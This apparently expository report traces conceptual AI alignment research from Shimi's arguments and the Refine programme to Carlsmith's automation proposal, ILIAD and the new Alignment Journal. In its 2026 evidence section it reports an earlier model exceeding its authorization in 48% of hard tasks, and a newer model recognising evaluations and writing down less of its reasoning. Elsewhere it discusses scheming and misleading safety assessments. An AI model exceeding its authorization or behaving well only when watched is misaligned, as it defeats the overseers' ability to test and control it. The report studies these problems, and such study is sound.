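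Shimi knew this could do harm by taking away a useful habit. A commenter added that a new method would rarely be better in every respect, because the rest of a researcher's work has adapted to the old one. Shimi agreed and said that researchers should replace a method only after they had seen their own habits and some alternatives.

A commenter who had left academic physics after a PhD pointed out that every historical example uses at least one of the supposedly dispensable activities. Faraday ran experiments, for instance, and Einstein unified and formalized. Physicists also divide the labour, so a theorist who runs no experiments may depend on people who do. Shimi clarified that he meant only that no single activity is always required. The commenter agreed, but had thought this was obvious.

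The commenter offered a different explanation for why intelligent people keep to one method. As a student, they had used their supervisor's method while trying to understand the reasons for it, but the pressure to publish left too little time to examine its assumptions. If that is typical, researchers may already know that their methods are questionable and need time or different incentives. The interviews don't show which explanation is right, because they recorded which activities researchers found burdensome, not why they kept doing them.

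The choice of examples is also a problem. Einstein and Faraday are famous because later experiments and mathematics supported them, so their cases don't show how often researchers who skipped those steps were wrong. Shimi quoted a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, about the many times armchair reasoning had failed. But the proposal needed either a comparison with those failures or evidence that therapy had improved a researcher's work, and in September 2022 it had neither.

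### Carlsmith's test

Carlsmith approached the same problem in April 2025 by asking which alignment research people could safely hand over to AI systems. He classifies research as conceptual based on how others can evaluate it rather than the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough in the ordinary sense, but it falls outside Carlsmith's category because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

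The definition leaves out Turner's proofs, but Carlsmith adds that formal methods cannot establish whether a formalization captures the intuitive idea, so judging this remains conceptual work. A computer could check Turner's proofs, but not whether keeping options open in a small model is the behaviour people should fear from advanced AI. The two definitions therefore agree about the part of the work that is hardest to judge, which the earlier dispute over formalization also came to focus on.

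Carlsmith counts the early work on debate as conceptual because researchers could not properly test it when it appeared. He says the same proposal would have been empirical if they could have tested it immediately. For Shimi, by contrast, a new idea about how to align AI is conceptual whether or not an experiment is available.

Carlsmith argued that people should automate the checkable research first. Scientists have a fairly good record of evaluating work when they can use experiments or formal methods. Disagreements last much longer in philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where people mostly have to think and argue. AI systems as good as the best human researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on ways to evaluate AI work. These include using AI assistants to find errors, examining a model's internal workings, and detecting scheming, in which a system deceives people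 to gain power. People could then use the improved methods to judge AI's conceptual research.

He expected that safe superintelligence would need conceptual advances that nobody could test directly, but he was cautiously optimistic that building the automated researchers would not require such advances.

A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that ordinary science also depends on conceptual work. The commenter had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals and found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. A researcher who trusted only experiments could repeat both measurements, get the same results and conclude that biology is messy. According to the commenter, the figures differed because one experiment rested on a false assumption about what it measured. The shorter time was apparently how long the chemical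 takes to leave the gap between cells, not how long the cells take to reabsorb it.

Carlsmith replied that this takes conceptual thinking but is not conceptual research in his sense, because others can test the explanation once somebody suggests it. The commenter objected that a person can usually check an AI system's report that a paper is missing something, but has no comparable way to check a report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answered that, provided the system is not scheming, developers face the same difficulty when they use AI to improve AI, and have strong commercial reasons to solve it. The commenter roughly agreed, but warned that the solution might require systems very different from current ones, which would upset many other expectations.

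Carlsmith showed that alignment research may be no harder to automate than other science, but missing a consideration can do more damage in alignment. A company that overlooks a way for its model to fail may release a dangerous system, whereas it would only lose some efficiency by overlooking a better design.

Another commenter thought Carlsmith should drop the categories and talk only about how easy progress is to verify. The commenter argued that perceptive scientists often work out the truth from hints, then collect increasingly direct evidence until everyone else has to accept it, as happened with plate tectonics. Philosophers rarely get that evidence, so bad ideas survive and their supporters can rise in the profession. Carlsmith agreed that ease of verification was what ultimately mattered, but still wanted to consider what makes progress easy or hard to verify.

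*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* supports part of Carlsmith's comparison. It argues only that safety research does not differ drastically from research in other fields, and it grants that nobody can safely try out techniques on a superintelligence. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that even if the AIs doing the research are not scheming, they could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments, because alignment involves many "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise. Carlsmith had already conceded that deciding whether a system is safe means combining many kinds of evidence, and that this is partly conceptual work. Automating the checkable research first would give people more evidence for that decision, but they would still have to make it.

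### Evidence from 2026

Researchers can now test behaviour that in 2021 they mostly argued about. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September launch page for that model, reported a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its authorization. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while Astra never did.

This weakens Shimi's claim about direct access. Astra may not be the kind of system he had in mind, but it is much closer than anything available in 2022, and OpenAI could measure what it did. It is harder to establish whether the score shows that the model is safe, because Astra often recognises that it is being evaluated, according to Transformer. Its written reasoning mentioned this much more often than Sol's did, and the true rate of recognition may be even higher because Astra writes down less of its reasoning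 than earlier models. The independent evaluator Apollo Research concluded that this awareness made its own tests much less useful.

In discussing Newtonian response, Shimi described how a system may react to a test, so that researchers cannot interpret the result without some idea of what is happening inside the system. A model that recognises a test might behave well simply because it can tell what the testers want, or it might do so as part of a longer plan, which is the kind of deception that had interested Shimi. Researchers need a clear concept of deception to know which further experiment would distinguish these two explanations.

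The history of complexity theory now looks less reassuring than Shimi suggested. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether all the logical conditions in a list, each involving three true-or-false variables, can hold at once. It stated that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Nobody had proved it, but researchers assumed it to show that many other problems were hard.

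In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis by finding an algorithm whose running time the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) described as scaling roughly like exp(n/√log(n)). The exponent still grows, but more slowly than n. For a million variables it would be about a quarter of n, ignoring constants. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) covered the refutation as that week's big news in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

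Neither the long failure to find a faster algorithm nor the hypothesis's usefulness elsewhere was a reliable sign that the hypothesis was true. This report's own inference is that alignment researchers should be cautious about borrowing complexity theorists' strategies, since indirect evidence could mislead even researchers who define their problems exactly. The case against those strategies is far from complete. P versus NP remains open, and the new algorithm is much too slow to settle it, so the evidence Shimi cited may still support the right conclusion. Other conjectures have fared better. Days after the refutation, Aaronson (2026) announced in *Podcast about the Topic* a talk by Dana Moshkovitz on a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems.

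Complexity theorists could also correct their mistake once somebody found an algorithm, and they lost little by being wrong until then. Someone who relies on a mistaken argument that an AI system is safe may discover the error only after releasing the system.

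## Refine and later support for conceptual researchers, 2022 to 2026

While Shimi was working out how to judge conceptual research, he was also trying to get more people to do it. He led the epistemology team at Conjecture, an alignment company that launched in April 2022. He created Refine mostly because he was frustrated that conceptual research was growing so slowly. Conjecture's managers had liked the idea since before he formally joined, because they wanted to try as many approaches to alignment as possible.

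Shimi thought that none of the existing approaches looked like a full solution, but he expected many of them to be "productive mistakes", failed attempts that others can build on. He pointed readers to the philosopher Hasok Chang's history of how chemists learned to count atoms, which describes one such mistake. In the early 1800s John Dalton thought water had one hydrogen atom for each oxygen atom. The formula was wrong, but Dalton had connected atoms to the weights that chemists measured, and this helped them correct it. Shimi concluded that answers in difficult subjects usually come from many people's partial attempts, so he wanted more people trying very different approaches.

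Dalton's mistake was productive partly because chemists could test it by weighing and measuring. Alignment researchers often have no comparable test and may need years to tell a productive mistake from an ordinary one, so Refine had to rely on the judgement of experienced researchers.

Shimi saw several obstacles to this variety. Newcomers mostly learned from established conceptual researchers and absorbed their assumptions about what the problem was, which made it hard to think of very different approaches. Many people believed they first had to read all the earlier literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning. Shimi thought a few key ideas and basic mathematics were often enough. Newcomers who worked alone still got almost no feedback, a problem he had raised when arguing for the journal.

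Shimi thought existing programmes did not solve this. SERI MATS placed newcomers with established researchers to work on those researchers' agendas, which he called the accelerated PhD model. The latest AI Safety Camp, which he had helped with, worked the same way. AGI Safety Fundamentals taught the field largely as Richard Ngo saw it, and did not aim to produce research. PIBBSS, a fellowship for people from other fields that study intelligent behaviour, aimed for variety, but not necessarily for new alignment researchers or approaches. Shimi thought its fellows might make good candidates for Refine.

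### How Refine worked

Shimi modelled Refine on start-up incubators such as Y Combinator. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the first cohort, which ran from August to October 2022, first in France and then at Conjecture's offices in London. The five participants received a stipend, travel and housing. They were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

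Participants were to spend two weeks reading and debating the history and philosophy of science and the reasons alignment is hard to study. For the next ten weeks, they would propose ideas and discuss with Shimi the assumptions behind each one, what was interesting about it and where it failed. If an idea had no clear next step or was not a priority, participants would write it up and start another. Otherwise they would pursue the questions the discussion had raised.

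Shimi was the only mentor. He wanted the mentor to be a generalist who could see the merits and faults of almost any approach, because a specialist would tend to steer people towards their own subject. This arrangement also saved the time of conceptual researchers, who were scarce. Byrnes, Kosoy, Hubinger, Wentworth and Ramana Kumar agreed to look at the work of at least a few participants at the end and say whether it excited them. Shimi worried that constant judgement would wear participants down, so he planned to evaluate them only at selection and after the programme.

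Although Shimi was a generalist, his assumptions shaped Refine. He reported in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) that, apart from feedback on ideas, the group had mostly discussed epistemological vigilance and "Unbounded Atomic Optimization", his own way of framing the alignment problem. Participants who had avoided one mentor's view of alignment therefore spent three months with Shimi's. He partly intended this, as he wanted to bias them towards what he considered the core questions, but because he was the only mentor, all five got the same bias.

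### The score of 0 out of 5

Refine's goal was to produce conceptual researchers with their own radically different agendas. Shimi's role models for them were Wentworth, Kosoy, Hubinger, Byrnes and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. By November 2022, a few weeks after the cohort finished, two participants were pursuing research bets, which were ideas promising enough to try for a few months before deciding whether to continue. Neither bet was radically different from established approaches. Another participant was still developing a bet, another had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and the last felt they needed more training before working on alignment directly. Shimi scored this 0 out of 5 and said the pilot had failed by its original measure.

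He was pleased with much of the rest. The participants had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, some of which he found exciting. In an exit survey, all five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers told him the participants now understood the problem deeply, and he expected most or all of the five to make relevant contributions.

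The score is weak evidence of how often a programme like this would succeed. If each participant independently had a one in five chance of developing a radically new agenda, a cohort of five would still produce none about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and one in five would be a remarkable rate for a three-month programme. The result is evidence against very high rates, because all five would fail only about 3% of the time if the chance were one in two. Shimi also scored the participants within weeks, whereas a new agenda may take years to develop.

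The good results are just as hard to interpret. Shimi had no comparison group, such as similar applicants he had turned down or people who spent the same months at SERI MATS. Participants who said that Refine had been more useful than the alternative were guessing, because they had not tried the alternative. Two of them already knew the field well and might have written some of the posts anyway. Other researchers praised the participants' understanding, which is not the same as being excited by their research.

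Shimi thought he had not focused enough on his goal. He had advertised in the effective altruist and rationalist communities, where many alignment researchers come from, so he was never going to recruit a linguist or a sociologist. He thought he should have selected only people who wanted to start on conceptual alignment immediately, could bear the strain of independent research, had their own ideas, and could make mistakes and learn from them. Every participant needed to improve in at least one of these areas. He also thought the programme should have begun with structured exercises, a search for as many flaws as possible in accounts of alignment, and a broad survey of current research. Participants would then have reached a detailed understanding sooner, and he would have spent less effort translating their ideas into a form relevant to alignment.

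All of this is plausible, but we can't tell from a single cohort which change would have mattered. The last suggestion conflicts somewhat with Refine's rationale, because a tour of current research would introduce participants to the assumptions Shimi wanted them to avoid. If participants need that tour to produce worthwhile work quickly, the people who told newcomers to read the literature were at least partly right.

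Shimi also came to doubt Refine's goal of training people to find new research directions. He argued that it left the hardest questions to the next generation: what would actually solve alignment, and who is best suited to doing it. That might make sense if advanced AI were a long way off, or for someone with no ideas of their own. But he thought the epistemology team had a promising and neglected plan, and he considered himself worse at field-building than almost every field-builder he knew. Conjecture therefore planned no second cohort.

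These are good reasons for Shimi to have stopped, but they depend on what else he could do with his time, and a funder can't decide from them whether to pay someone else to try. Nothing in Refine's results contradicts his 2021 claim that conceptual research was short of people. His view of SERI MATS had changed more. Earlier that year he had described it as supplying researchers to established agendas, but he now praised it for "scaling conceptual alignment research" and said it seemed open to using some of Refine's ideas.

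### Where the people went

Shimi later dedicated his newsletter to the study of methods in every field, from the sciences to crafts and games, and did not mention alignment when he announced the change. He wrote that epistemology now interested him mainly as a way to explain why methods work. His first large subject was how researchers reconstruct family trees, which biologists do for species, linguists for languages and textual scholars for copies of a manuscript. The choice continues his old objection to treating physics as the model for all science. Conjecture also took up other work, and in December 2024 it published a roadmap for building what it called "Cognitive Software".

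Two of the participants went on to start or lead organisations for theoretical work. Leake founded Orthogonal, which works on agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they reason. Leake wrote that Orthogonal largely shared MIRI's model of AI risk, so it stayed close to established approaches. Gietelink Oldenziel posted the announcement of Timaeus, the theory start-up whose researchers later helped found Sequent. In June 2024, *Announcing ILIAD* (Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2024) invited people to a conference on theoretical alignment, and about 120 attended that summer.

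ILIAD has since grown beyond a conference. According to Iliad's *Announcement*, its 2026 training consisted of a month-long course in London, which started in April with about 16 people, and a three-month mentored research fellowship. Iliad, whose executive director is Gietelink Oldenziel, hopes to run double cohorts in London and the San Francisco Bay Area every month in 2027 if it finds the money and the applicants.

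A Refine participant is leading Iliad, a much larger effort to train people in theory, but its design is close to what Shimi had wanted to avoid. Iliad selects students for its course based on excellence in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science, and its fellows have mentors. Shimi had told newcomers that they did not need advanced mathematics, and he had kept specialists from serving as mentors. Iliad's growth suggests that people want this kind of training, but nobody has compared the two programs to see whether Iliad's produces more original ideas.

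### The Alignment Journal

ILIAD also revived the idea of a journal. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, complained that conceptual, mathematically abstract and long-term alignment research lacked a good venue among academic journals and conferences. Shimi had said much the same in 2021. They did not cite his proposal and could easily have reached the same idea independently.

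They had just published nine workshop papers from the first conference. This had taken more than eight months, which they called "silly", and had been a heavy burden because it was nobody's main job. They had also randomly assigned each author two papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. But enough researchers had submitted papers, which had been the main uncertainty, and the overall quality was good. For the next issue they offered reviewers about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. They also asked one reviewer of each accepted paper to write a summary for readers, including the paper's strengths, weaknesses and caveats.

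Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, who later started the Alignment Journal, reprinted some of these summaries as examples. One concerns a paper by Demski on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation. Demski proved that in certain problems such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided it trusts itself to follow its own advice. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, warned that the theorems relied on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic. He thought the paper's contribution was to clarify a concept by formalizing it, particularly by defining what makes a decision problem a fair test. A researcher can use such a summary to decide whether to read the paper, but could not do so from a bare acceptance. The summary also shows that reviewers can examine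 conceptual work closely, at least when its author has made it formal.

MacKinlay and Riedel announced the Alignment Journal in 2026, with an initial focus on conceptual and theoretical research. They hoped to take the first submissions in April at the earliest. When they published the journal's scope, they were still inviting only selected authors and planned to open it to everyone in October. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that it was open for submissions, as planned. No Refine participant is among the staff, editors or advisers the journal named, though ILIAD, its sister project, gave it substantial help. Kosoy, one of Refine's outside evaluators, is a senior editor.

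The editors want papers whose main claim would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. This could be a theorem, a formal framework or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". They also welcome negative results, including attempts at formalization that failed for a reason the author can explain. They judge submissions by three criteria:

- Correctness: readers should be able to believe the claims, and authors must state serious caveats prominently, in the abstract if necessary.
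- Insight: the paper must advance a principled understanding of intelligent systems. It need not be strictly new, so a good synthesis can qualify.
- Value: for at least some alignment researchers, the paper should be the most valuable thing to read now.

The editors accept experiments that support or challenge a general claim of this kind, and they have expressed interest in rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced systems. They reject three kinds of paper without review: benchmark papers, measurements of a model's behavioural tendencies that offer no theoretical or conceptual advance, and interpretability reports that make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. OpenAI's figures on how often its models exceeded their authorization would therefore not be enough by themselves, but an experiment that tested a general claim about when training produces such behaviour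 might be.

The editors draw a different line from Shimi's. They consider how broadly a paper's claim applies, and they accept experiments whose claims apply broadly enough. This rule avoids the difficulty he had with MIRI's software experiments. It also excludes some work he would have called conceptual, because the editors reject research agendas and position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

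### Shimi's plan and Carey's conditions

In 2021 Shimi had a design for a journal but nobody to run it. The new journal has two managing editors, a software lead, a head of operations and funding for its first year. Like Shimi, its founders preferred a journal to a conference, and they accept substantially extended versions of conference papers, as he had suggested.

Shimi wanted signed reviews published beside each paper, but MacKinlay and Riedel thought public reviewing makes people less honest and more defensive. They planned to keep the discussion confidential, publish a summary, and by default name the reviewers once a paper was accepted. They also planned to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000. Under one possible schedule, a reviewer of a 20-page paper would earn $600 for a standard review within three weeks, or $1,500 for an excellent review within two weeks if they also wrote the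 summary. MacKinlay and Riedel considered about $3,000 per paper reasonable, given that a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

Carey had opposed a journal in 2021 but expected the balance of pros and cons to change within three years at most. The Alignment Journal opened nearly six years later and did not clearly meet Carey's conditions. It comes closest to meeting the one about editors. Carey wanted about three strongly committed tenured professors from top-ten universities, and the board includes Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Andrew Saxe of University College London. The advisers include Scott Aaronson and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, but advisers do not normally handle papers.

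Carey had also asked for more than 20 great papers a year that could not get into other top venues. Nine workshop papers from a first conference are well short of that, and some of them might have been accepted elsewhere. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel said that conferences and companies now produced vastly more safety research, as Carey had wanted, but they thought most of it leaned towards near-term questions that experiments can answer. This supports Shimi's August 2021 claim that better access to the big venues had mainly helped applied research.

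The concern for prestige has also affected which conceptual research the journal will take. When the founders announced it, a LessWrong commenter asked whether it would accept very speculative philosophy, arguing that most of the key questions in alignment still lack basic concepts. One of the team replied that publishing in fields with less objective standards was risky for a new technical journal, because even a slight impression of softness could hurt it at the start. They added that a journal would be pointless if it excluded the work that mattered, and invited people to suggest philosophical papers as models. The scope now includes moral philosophy, and the philosopher Seth Lazar is a senior editor. However, an Alignment Forum post alone is not enough, because authors must normally post their paper on a standard preprint server.

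The first papers listed on the Alignment Journal's homepage are mostly mathematical. One is about when a person can safely let a panel of AI reviewers approve another AI system's actions, even if no reviewer shares all of the person's goals. Suppose someone wants a project to be both cheap and safe, and one reviewer cares only about cost while the other cares only about safety. Any change that both reviewers consider an improvement is also an improvement for that person. The paper extends this idea to panels that may overrule some objections, and gives the exact condition under which their approval is safe.

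Two of the other papers also prove general results, one about when optimizing for an imperfect version of human values ends in catastrophe, and one about whether capable agents must contain a model of their environment. The fourth surveys the limitations of proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI. According to the homepage, these papers needed nine reviewers and had three, so the editors still had to find six, even though reviewers were paid.
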